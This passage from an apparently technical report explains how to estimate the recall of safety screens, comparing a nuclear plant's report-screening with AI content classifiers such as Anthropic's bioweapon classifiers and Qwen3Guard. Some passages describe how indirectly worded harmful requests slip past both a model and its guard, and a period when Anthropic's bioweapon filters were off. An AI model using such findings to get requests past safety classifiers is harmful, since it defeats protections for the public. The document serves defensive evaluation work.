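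To work out what gets past both the model and the screen, an operator needs to know how often the model fails in each category and what share of those failures the screen catches (its recall). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely, by category, on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI ran these tests without the system-level safeguards, so the scores can show where a classifier is most needed but do not measure a classifier's recall.

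### Weighting high-consequence cases in training

A common way to favour recall is to penalise misses more heavily during training. Training adjusts a classifier to minimise the total penalty over labelled examples. The usual penalty for a score of *q* is −log *q* if the example is high-consequence and −log(1 − *q*) if it is harmless. Weighting multiplies the first penalty by some number *w*.

Suppose that reports with a certain wording are high-consequence with probability *p*. The average penalty for giving them the score *q* is

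−*wp* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = *wp* ÷ (*wp* + 1 − *p*). If the screen flags everything that scores at least 0.5, it flags a report when *wp* is at least 1 − *p*, or in other words when

*p* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + *w*).

A weight of 24 therefore gives a flagging point of 4%. This is the cost rule, with *w* equal to the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a review, which in EPRI's example is $2,400 ÷ $100 = 24. Weighting leaves the reports in the same order, so the operator could have trained the classifier without weights, set the threshold at 4%, and had the same misses and false alarms.

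Including each high-consequence example 24 times in the training set has the same effect as giving it a weight of 24. Changing the mix of the training set also acts as a weight. If half of the training examples are high-consequence but only 1% of the real stream is, the scores come out as if the operator had used a weight of 99, and a score of 0.5 means a 1% probability that an item in the real stream is high-consequence.

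An operator can mistakenly count the severity of a miss twice, once in the training weight and again in the threshold. If the classifier was trained with a weight of 24 and the operator then applies a 4% threshold to its scores, the screen flags every report with a true probability above about 0.17%.

Giving different kinds of case different weights can change how a classifier ranks reports, as well as move the threshold. If top-level problems have a weight of 1,000 and middling ones a weight of 1, a report with a 1% chance of being top-level, and otherwise harmless, scores higher than a report with a 50% chance of being middling. Equal weights would reverse that order. The weighted classifier ranks reports by expected loss, which suits a plant with limited reviewing time.

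Weighting also has more effect if the classifier is too simple to fit the true probabilities everywhere. Such a classifier has to be inaccurate somewhere, and heavier weights push it to be accurate on high-consequence cases. A large model, by contrast, may fit every training example almost perfectly, so its penalties are all close to zero and multiplying them by *w* changes little. Weighting also doesn't add information. If there are only fifty serious reports, the classifier may learn to react to the name of a pump that happens to appear in ten of them, even if each report has a weight of 1,000.

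Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a weighting that improved the ranking, though it weights positions within a text rather than high-consequence cases. They trained a probe for Anthropic's system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their labels covered whole exchanges between user and model, but the probe produces a new score after every word or part of a word. In training, they gave the most weight to the positions where the probe's harm score was highest. When each version was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, the weighted probe let fewer attacks through than the unweighted one. Because both versions had the same refusal rate, the improvement came from better ranking rather than a stricter threshold.

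### Adding real and synthetic examples

If a classifier's training data has no examples of a certain kind of dangerous item, adding some may help where reweighting the data can't. Old incidents and reports from other plants can supply real examples. Synthetic examples can fill gaps. Anthropic, for instance, trains its weapons classifiers on synthetic data generated from written rules about what is allowed.

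Karne's experiments show how much the choice of training examples matters. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 harmful requests and tested it on the rest, which included 105 indirect requests that the model answers. After each round, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts. The table also shows false alarms on two sets of harmless prompts, one of 2,000 in indirect wording and one of 250 look-alikes, which contain a word that suggests harm, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The last column gives the average recall on 24 external test sets.

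| Training examples | Answered requests caught | False alarms, indirect | False alarms, look-alikes | Recall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
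| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for change | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When the training data included only harmful requests in three wordings, the guard caught nearly everything but also learned to treat indirect wording as a danger sign. Adding harmless requests in the same wordings removed most of the resulting false alarms. The penalty in the last row discouraged changes to the guard's scores for harmless text, and together with the extra harmless requests it halved the false alarms on look-alikes.

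To reduce false alarms, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects to the second row's training set, but recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. Most of these prompts are worded indirectly, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. When Karne added them to the fourth row's training set, recall on answered requests held up, but recall elsewhere fell back to 44%.

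Karne concludes that every style of writing in the training data should appear under both labels. If a plant generates synthetic reports of serious faults in full sentences, but its real routine reports are clipped notes, the classifier may learn to flag full sentences.

Karne also checked whether the unmodified guard could catch as much with a lower threshold. The next table compares it with the guard from the last row above.

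| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified: answered requests caught | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |
| Unmodified: false alarms, look-alikes | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Retrained: answered requests caught | 60% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Retrained: false alarms, look-alikes | 0% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 8.6% | 17.7% | 25.8% |

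Karne writes that the unmodified guard needs a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% to match the retrained guards' recall at 1%. By these figures, it falls short of that recall even at 10%.

The comparison at 1% somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because the retrained guard has many more false alarms on look-alikes. A fairer comparison sets both guards to flag about 8% of the look-alikes. The unmodified guard then catches 62% of the answered requests and flags 5% of ordinary prompts, while the retrained one catches 90% and flags 2%. But on the 24 outside test sets, their recall is about the same at these settings, at 62% and 60%. So retraining greatly improved detection of the kind of request it targeted, and elsewhere its main benefit was fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts.

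Retraining gave similar gains with Llama Guard 3 but increased false alarms more. Its recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 90%, and its false-alarm rate on look-alikes rose from 2% to 13%, even with the penalty.

### Separate thresholds and mandatory review

If a classifier scores each category of harm separately, the operator can set a separate threshold for each. With a review cost of $100, the cost rule puts the threshold at a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for faults that cost $1 million when missed, and about 1 in 100 for faults that cost $10,000. If that produces more flags than reviewers can handle, the plant should raise both thresholds by the same factor, say to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. A report right at the threshold then still has the same expected loss in both categories.

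The screen should flag a report if any of its scores reaches the threshold for that category. If software instead assigns each report to one category and applies only that threshold, it will check a grave fault that it has misclassified against a more lenient threshold. Flagging on any score produces more false alarms. Ten categories that each flag 1% of harmless reports can together flag up to 10%.

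Thresholds can also differ by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it applies stricter limits in some areas to users under 18. A stricter threshold makes sense for a high-risk user even if the potential harm is the same, because the same request is more likely to come with bad intent.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model. This burdens a harmless user less than a refusal would, so weighing false flags against misses allows a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Either a better classifier or a higher threshold that misses more could produce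 such a drop. Distinguishing between them would require the miss rate on the same set of dangerous requests before and after the update.

A mandatory-review rule sends certain items to human reviewers regardless of score. For example, a plant could require people to read every report about equipment that shuts down or cools the reactor. Suppose that 600 of its 10,000 reports a year concern such equipment, including 60 of the 100 high-consequence ones. The example screen, with its 5% miss rate and 10% false-alarm rate, would be expected to miss three of the 60. The rule catches those three, which reduces the expected misses from five a year to two. The screen already flags 111 of the 600 reports, so the rule adds 489 reviews a year. These extra reviews cost $48,900, or $16,300 for each miss avoided, which is cheap if a miss costs $10 million.

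Such a rule is easy to check, and it doesn't depend on the classifier's training data. But it covers only the hazards somebody thought to list, and it fails if the worker enters the wrong equipment number.

### A cheap screen in front of an expensive one

An accurate classifier may be too slow or costly to run on every item. Operators then run a cheap classifier first and send only the items it flags to the accurate one. The screen flags an item only if both classifiers do.

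When a second stage checks only the cases the first stage flags, the screen's overall recall is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the first stage flags 98% of high-consequence cases and the second flags 95% of those that reach it, the screen catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Improving the second stage can raise this to 98% at most.

The 95% has to be the second stage's recall on the cases that the first stage sends to it. If the operator measured it on all high-consequence cases, the combined recall is between 93% and 95%. It reaches 95% when the second stage would also have missed every case that the first stage misses, so overlapping misses don't lower the combined recall.

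Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's system this way. They started from an older design with separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer, and replaced these with one classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but needed 50% more computing. They then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, which sent on about 10% of traffic. Because the small classifier had to process everything, it accounted for about 77% of the total computing.

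In the final design, a probe replaces the small classifier. It uses activations that the protected model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, and refuses if the result is above a second threshold.

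| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, which the system scored without blocking anything. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and 50 would have ended in a refusal. The first stage could flag that many because a flag only led to a closer look. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4.0.

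Anthropic also calls the refusal rate an 87% drop, but this is relative to the 0.38% reported for the first published version of the system. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the design with two ordinary classifiers refused less. The probe system's advantages were its cost and its results in attack tests, where it had the lowest rate of serious failures. (Anthropic gives the 0.05% as a share of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues give it as a share of all queries. With so few refusals in total, the difference hardly matters.)

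The refusal rate gives no information about misses. In the two-classifier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag "the vast majority" of the examples in their internal attack data. The whole screen's recall on such examples can't exceed that share, which they don't quantify.

OpenAI reportedly uses a different first stage, a fast classifier that detects whether the content is about biology. Recognising a topic should be easier than recognising misuse, so the first stage can miss less, but the second stage then has to handle many harmless biology questions.

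### Screens that can each flag an item

The other way to combine two screens is to let either one flag an item. A high-consequence case then gets through only if both miss it. If each has a miss rate of 5% and their misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). With 100 high-consequence reports a year, that is one miss every four years on average.

Misses are rarely independent, because a case that is hard for one screen is often hard for the other. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between the misses, the share of cases that both miss is

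*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

For two miss rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.25% + 2.4%, or about 2.6%. The plant now misses between two and three reports a year, about ten times as many as it would if the misses were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the rate, from 0.25% to 0.7%.

A model that refuses dangerous requests and a guard that flags them are one such pair. In Karne's test, the model answered 53% of the indirect requests, and Qwen3Guard missed 60% of those same requests. If the two had failed independently, 32% of the requests would have got past both. About 39% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the two kinds of failure.

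Karne traced part of the overlap to a shared reliance on blunt wording. Karne measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between indirect and blunt versions of the same request, then added that difference while the guard read other indirect requests. The guard flagged 100% of them, up from 26%, although their text was unchanged. Adding a random change of the same size had no effect, while adding a difference measured only on harmless requests raised the share flagged to 96%. Karne cautions that this is one experiment on one guard.

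Karne also tried all 21 pairs of seven screens on the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. WildGuard alone let 177 of them through, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let 153 through. When a flag from either screen counted, 108 got through, compared with about 80 if their misses had been independent. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. With its threshold loosened to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let 116 through, so adding WildGuard stopped only eight more.

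When Karne tightened both thresholds to bring the pair back to 1% false alarms, 163 requests got through, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Most of the lost benefit came from the tighter thresholds, though Karne attributes it to overlapping misses. By Karne's own estimate, 149 requests would have got through even if the misses had been independent, only four fewer than with gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

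Averaging two screens' scores can work better than letting either one flag a request. The average of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard let 133 requests through at 1% false alarms, though no other pair beat the best single guard. Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a classifier, which together let fewer attacks through than either did alone at the same refusal rate. The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

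Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the items being screened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from one of Anthropic's risk reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging that could have let someone look for misses afterwards.

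## Finding misses among the items the screen let through

An operator can learn a screen's precision with almost no extra work because people read the flagged items anyway, but learning its recall requires paying somebody to read items that passed.

### Why flagged items alone overstate recall

Suppose the plant with 10,000 reports a year reviews the 1,085 that the screen flagged and none of the 8,915 that passed. The only high-consequence reports it then knows of are the 95 that the screen caught, so recall appears to be 100% no matter how many the screen missed.

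Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when a scan looks abnormal, so they rarely find out about cancers in patients whose scans looked normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies published in major medical journals.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of those, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of them have cancer. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

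Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It treats the biopsied patients in each group as a sample of that group and scales their results up to the group's full size.

1. Of the abnormal scans checked, 50 in 75 were cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100.
2. Of the normal scans checked, 5 in 40 were cancer, which implies 50 cancers among all 400.
3. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%.

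For a screen that flags *F* items and passes *U*, let *a* be the share of checked flagged items that are high-consequence and *b* the same share among checked items that passed. Then

recall = *Fa* ÷ (*Fa* + *Ub*).

Here *a* is the screen's precision and *b* is its false-omission rate. Even a small error in *b* matters, because *U* is usually very large.

The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who was checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if doctors also use other information to decide which patients to check, the shares *a* and *b* can be wrong too. A plant would have this problem if an engineer reread only the passed reports that looked suspicious. That is a good way to find misses, but scaling up the results would overestimate their number. If several screens jointly determine which items people check, the operator can use a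 version of the correction for multiple tests. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it for three tests.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure is unstable if the checks find few misses. In the cancer example, finding two misses instead of five among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single miss among the patients checked would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a heart imaging study found 32 misses, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its corrected recall of 65% by only about three percentage points.

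Checking more items doesn't help much if they contain few misses. In one simulation, 60% of patients were checked, but rarely the ones the test was likely to have missed. The 95% confidence intervals for the test's overall accuracy contained the true value only 67% of the time.

### Auditing a random sample

The simplest way to meet the assumption is to choose the passed items at random, as lawyers do in an elusion test.

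Suppose experts at the plant read a random 5% of the 8,915 reports that passed, or 446 reports. Each of the five misses has a 95% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all five are outside it is about 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the audit will usually find none of them.

If the screen had missed *M* reports, the chance of an audit finding none of them would be about 0.95 to the power *M*. That is just above 5% for 58 misses and just below 5% for 59, so an audit that finds none rules out 59 or more misses at 95% confidence, but not 58. With 58 misses and 95 catches, the miss rate would be 58 ÷ 153, or 38%.

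Larger audits do better, but they soon use up the savings from screening. The table assumes that each report costs $100 to read.

| Share audited | Reports read | Cost | Chance of finding none of the 5 misses | Misses still possible if none found | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 446 | $44,600 | 77% | 58 | 38% |
| 10% | 892 | $89,200 | 59% | 28 | 23% |
| 25% | 2,229 | $222,900 | 24% | 10 | 10% |
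| 50% | 4,458 | $445,800 | 3% | 4 | 4% |

An audit that does find a miss can be just as misleading. In a 5% audit, each miss found stands for 20, so the estimated recall is 100% with no misses found, 83% with one and 70% with two. None of the possible results equals the true figure of 95%. The estimated number of misses is right on average over many audits, but the plant does only one a year.

According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because a sample of that size is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. For the plant, two percent of the passed reports is 178, more than all the high-consequence reports in a year. The margin is narrower when elusion is close to zero, but an audit of 2,399 reports would still have a 21% chance of finding none of the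 five misses.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a polemic against poor practice in legal document review, argue that samples of this size can reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. They would use recall to compare search methods under controlled conditions, not to certify a particular search. Their objection is weaker for a screen that runs for years, because its audits add up. If the plant audits 5% of passed reports every year for ten years and never finds a miss, there could still have been up to 58 misses over the decade. With 950 catches in the same period, the miss rate would be at most 6%. This figure is an average for the decade, and it applies to the following year only if the screen and the reports stay much the same.

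At an AI company, misses may be far rarer. If one in 100,000 of the exchanges the screen let through is a miss, an auditor would have to read about 300,000 of those exchanges, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

### Reading more of the likeliest misses

An auditor can find more misses for the same effort by reading a larger share of the items that scored just below the threshold. Those items are then overrepresented in the sample, so the auditor has to weight the results to correct for this. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator does this by counting each miss found as 1/p misses, where p is the item's chance of being selected.

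Suppose that 500 of the 8,915 passed reports scored just below the threshold and contain four of the five misses. The other 8,415 scored lower and contain one.

| Band | Reports | Read | Weight of each report read | Misses in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 250 | 2 | 4 |
| Lower | 8,415 | 187 | 45 | 1 |

The auditor reads 437 reports, slightly fewer than in the 5% audit, but the chance of finding at least one miss rises from 23% to 94%. A typical audit would find two misses in the upper band and none in the lower one. The estimate is then 2 × 2 = 4 misses, and the estimated recall is 95 ÷ 99, or 96%.

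About one sample in 45 will also include the miss in the lower band. That adds 45 to the estimated number of misses, and the estimated recall drops to about 66%. Reading only the upper band would avoid such jumps, but it would make the estimate of misses too low on average. The estimate also wouldn't rise if the screen began to miss dozens of blandly worded reports that scored near zero, which are the reports for which the score is most wrong.

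Weighted sampling also provides less reassurance about the lower band. If the auditor finds no misses among the 187 reports read there, the band could still contain about 130, compared with 58 in the whole pool under the 5% random audit. Reading more of the high-scoring reports helps a plant find and fix misses, but ruling out a large hidden group requires spreading the reading more evenly.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant so that low-scoring items can still be selected. In three policy areas, these samples contained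 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted by views alone.

They also simulated what happens when sampling depends more strongly on the score. With 10,000 labels, sampling in proportion to the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score did, because a few low-scoring items then had enormous weights in the estimate. When they made the score less informative, the interval widened by up to 63% but the estimate stayed almost unbiased, so an operator can use a mediocre score to choose what to read.

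Sampling by score band can make recall estimates much less variable. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a classifier that identifies paragraphs about wages. Its recall was 95% on the full labelled set. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

A second classifier can also guide the search, and it may find misses that the first scored low. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, used one to look for hate crimes in Swedish police reports. Officers mark reports that suggest a hate motive, and experts read only those. In 2022, officers marked about 4,800 of some 1.5 million reports, and the experts confirmed 56% of those marked. Nobody knew how many hate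 crimes the officers had failed to mark.

Waldetoft and colleagues trained a classifier mainly on reports the experts had already judged and used its predictions to choose which others to read. One of their designs splits the reports into those the classifier predicts to be hate crimes and the rest, so that experts can concentrate on the first group. A better classifier gives a more precise estimate. Experts still need to sample the second group, and a small sample would leave its rate of hate crimes uncertain. If they read 200 of its reports and found no hate crimes, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a million such reports would contain 15,000 hate crimes, compared with the 2,695 the experts confirmed in all of 2022.

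Some methods that reduce labeling don't help find misses among passed items. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) shrinks a benchmark of financial transactions by keeping every illicit one and weighting a sample of the rest. Recall on the smaller set is exact only because the benchmark already labels every illicit transaction. An auditor of passed items doesn't yet know which ones the screen should have caught, so can't select them all in this way.

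### Comparing the screen with a second source

The operator can also estimate misses from cases that come to light in some other way. Suppose staff who don't know what the screen decided recognise 20 high-consequence problems in the course of their own work. The screen had caught 19 of them. If it caught the same share of all high-consequence cases, its 95 catches are 95% of the total, which is

95 × 20 ÷ 19 = 100.

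Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of animal populations. The screen and the staff together found 96 different cases, so the estimate implies four more that neither found.

With only 20 staff cases, the estimate is imprecise. At 95% confidence, catching 19 out of 20 is compatible with a recall as low as 78%, which would mean about 121 cases in total.

A worse problem arises when the screen and the staff both catch only the obvious cases. Suppose the plant had 160 high-consequence cases. In 100 of them the danger was obvious, and the screen caught 95 of these while staff recognised 20, with 19 in common. The other 60 were slow degradations described in routine language, and both the screen and the staff missed all of them. The plant would have the same three counts as before and would again estimate 100 cases and a recall of 95%, although the true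 recall would be 59%.

The estimated total can also be too high if staff don't report problems they know the screen has flagged, because this reduces the overlap between the two sources. The operator can't detect either kind of dependence from two sources alone. Adding a source that works differently, such as equipment failure records, would help, because a failed pump appears in them even if someone described its earlier leak in bland terms.

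Document reviewers have adapted a related method to decide when to stop reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates how many relevant documents remain unfound, and its cautious version uses the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. The method performed well in simulations, but it needed a new way of sampling documents because the standard estimators couldn't be applied directly to the usual review process. A plant that only compares what its existing channels find has no such sampling design.

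### When the reviewers are wrong

An audit can be no more accurate than its reference labels. EPRI says that in corrective action programmes, people make errors in 1% to 2% of highly important fields and in more than 25% of trend codes, which are labels for analysing patterns across reports. It calls these figures anecdotal.

When misses are rare, even a 1% error rate among reviewers can produce far more false misses than real ones. Suppose the experts who read the 446 passed reports wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as high-consequence. They will report four or five false misses, while the expected number of real misses in the sample is 0.25. When the sample counts are scaled up by 20, the false misses add about 89 to the estimated total, and the estimated recall falls from 95% to about 50%.

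The plant can fix most of this with little work by having other experts judge each apparent miss independently, since there will be only a handful. Weighted samples need this check even more. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which checks a model for finding pregnancies in police crash reports, notes that its sample had only 15 draws from one band, so a single mislabelled item there would have had a weight above 300.

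The opposite error, calling a dangerous report harmless, is harder to fix because nobody rereads the reports that the first expert dismissed. If experts recognise only 80% of the high-consequence reports they read, the audit will overlook a fifth of the screen's misses in its sample. Experts may also dismiss a fifth of the dangerous reports that the screen correctly flagged. The screen's recall is then still 95%, but the plant acts on only 76% of its high-consequence reports. An audit should therefore include some flagged reports that reviewers dismissed. Grossman and Cormack criticise vendors of legal software for a similar omission: they measure the software's recall but ignore what people discard before and after it runs.

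Experts also disagree about which items a screen should catch. Grossman and Cormack expect an expert who judges a whole collection of legal documents to score about 65% on both recall and precision when measured against a second expert's independent judgements. With a majority vote of three experts, they expect about 75%. Relevance to a lawsuit is probably vaguer than danger to a reactor, so these figures may not apply to safety screening. But an operator that measures a recall of 95% should know how often two of its own experts agree.

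Reviewers who know the screen's decision may be swayed by it. Grossman and Cormack compare them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. They argue that the estimate can be wrong by any amount if reviewers know or can guess the screen's decision.

### AI judges as auditors

A language model can read every item the screen let through for a small fraction of what human reviewers cost. Pinterest uses one to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues say this cut operating costs more than tenfold. Before a measurement goes live, they compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, they keep sending a random part of the sample to human reviewers.

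False positives are the main difficulty. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of its positive labels are wrong. The usual remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction. If *r* is the judge's recall, *f* its false-positive rate and *q* the share of items it labels positive, the true share is

(*q* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

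Suppose a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate *f* of 0.1% reads all 8,915 passed reports at the plant. It will flag about 13 of them, four or five of which are real misses. To apply the correction, the plant needs to know *f* very accurately. If the plant tested the judge on 1,000 harmless reports and saw one false positive, the 95% confidence interval for *f* would run from 0.003% to 0.56%. The corrected number of misses could then be anything from 0 to about 14.

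The plant would do better to have people read the 13 reports. The judge is then a second screen, and its false positives only add some reading time. But its misses remain unknown, and they may well be the same bland reports that the first screen missed. The plant still needs people to read a random sample of the reports that both screens let through.

Recent statistical work makes better use of a small set of human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates how often a language model fails by combining such a set with a much larger one labelled only by a judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with newer estimators that use the human labels to correct the judge's average. *Metric Match* (2026) selects which items people should label, and needed 32.5% fewer labels on average to reach a given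 accuracy, but it measures how closely a judge's scores correlate with human ones rather than finding rare misses.

All of these methods still require known misses. Measuring whether a judge recognises 90% or 50% of the cases that slip past a screen requires a collection of such cases. The plant produces only five a year, but deliberately planted cases can supply more.

### What a 5% to 10% audit can detect

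EPRI recommends that plants take a random sample of the reports the software would have automated, put them through the normal manual process, and compare the results. The sampling rate should be high for a new system or after a large change, and settle at 5% to 10% in the long term. Reviewers should not know they are handling a quality check. At the example plant, a 5% sample would add 446 passed reports to the queue of 1,085 flagged ones.

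Such an audit measures common errors well. If 4% of automated decisions were wrong, a sample of 446 would contain about 18 errors, enough to distinguish a rate near 4% from one near 10%. The audit also has a good chance of showing that a screen has failed badly, as the table shows.

| High-consequence reports missed in the year | 5% audit finds at least one | 10% audit finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
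| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% |

The plant would probably find out within a year if the screen's recall fell from 95% to 50%, but with a 5% audit it probably wouldn't find out if the number of misses doubled from five to ten. The plant also couldn't determine from a single miss which of these had happened.

EPRI warns that a plant will struggle to verify a software error rate close to or below that of its manual process, because it can't easily tell whether the software or the reviewer made a given mistake. The example screen's false-omission rate is 0.06%, well below the 1% to 2% error rate that EPRI attributes to people.

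EPRI also suggests comparing the software with the manual process rather than with perfection, and estimates that the manual process is 95% to 99% accurate on most decisions. That comparison is fair for routine fields, but when dangers are rare, a screen that flagged nothing would also reach 99% accuracy. A fair comparison for rare dangers would need the recall of both the software and the manual process on the same high-consequence reports.

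Audits also provide new training data. EPRI says plants must exclude automated records from future training if nobody has reviewed them. Otherwise the model learns from its own decisions and grows more confident in them, whether or not they are right. Suppose the screen passes five reports of an unfamiliar valve fault. If the plant adds them to the training set as harmless, the retrained model will probably give the next such report an even lower score. The screen is then less likely to flag that report, and an audit that favours high scores is less likely to select it.

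Waldetoft and colleagues did train on unreviewed reports. They added 50,000 random ones and assumed that none were hate crimes. They expected this to do little harm, because only about 0.4% of police reports are hate crimes. Their classifier also hadn't chosen the reports, so its errors couldn't feed back into its training. In the plant's case, wrong labels would be just as rare, but they would all be on the kinds of items that the screen already misses.

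If the plant trains a classifier only on flagged and audited reports, it has to correct for how it chose them. In the example, it has labels for all 1,085 flagged reports but only 446 of the passed ones. Giving each audited report a weight of 20 restores the proportions of flagged and passed reports in the real stream.

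## Testing with planted and simulated cases when real ones are rare

A plant with 100 high-consequence reports a year might get only three about a particular safety system. If the screen flags all three, that is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because a screen that misses half of such reports would still flag all three one time in eight. The most serious categories may have no real cases at all, so the operator has to measure the miss rate with planted or simulated ones.

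### Old, planted and invented cases

Reports of past incidents are the most realistic substitutes for new cases. The plant can run them through the current screen, provided that it did not train the classifier on them. However, an archive contains only the incidents that somebody eventually recognised. Staff may also have edited a report once they knew the cause, so the plant should use the text as the worker first submitted it.

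A planted case enters live traffic without the reviewers' knowledge, so it tests the whole screening process, including the software settings and the reviewers' handling of flagged cases. Cunningham and colleagues found in testing that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through, however good the classifier was. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year, a single request planted on the first day would probably have revealed the problem.

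The operator has to withdraw a planted case before anyone acts on it. WBUR (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped scans into the normal workload of radiologists at a Boston hospital. If a radiologist found cancer in one, the researchers immediately revealed that the scan was planted, so that nobody wasted time trying to alert the patient's doctor.

Synthetic cases, written by people or by a language model, can cover accidents that have never happened. They are also easy to produce in large numbers, which can lead people to overestimate how much evidence they provide. Suppose a language model writes 300 reports based on ten scenarios, and the screen's decision depends only on the scenario. The plant has then effectively run ten trials rather than 300, and even if the screen catches everything, its miss rate on such scenarios could still be as high as 26%.

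Operators can also pay people to try to get harmful items past the screen, which is called red-teaming. Red-teamers search for weaknesses, so their successes show that a weakness exists but not how often ordinary use would expose it.

### Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Airports routinely plant test cases. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records every hit and miss, and if the screener reports the threat, it reveals that the threat was fictional.

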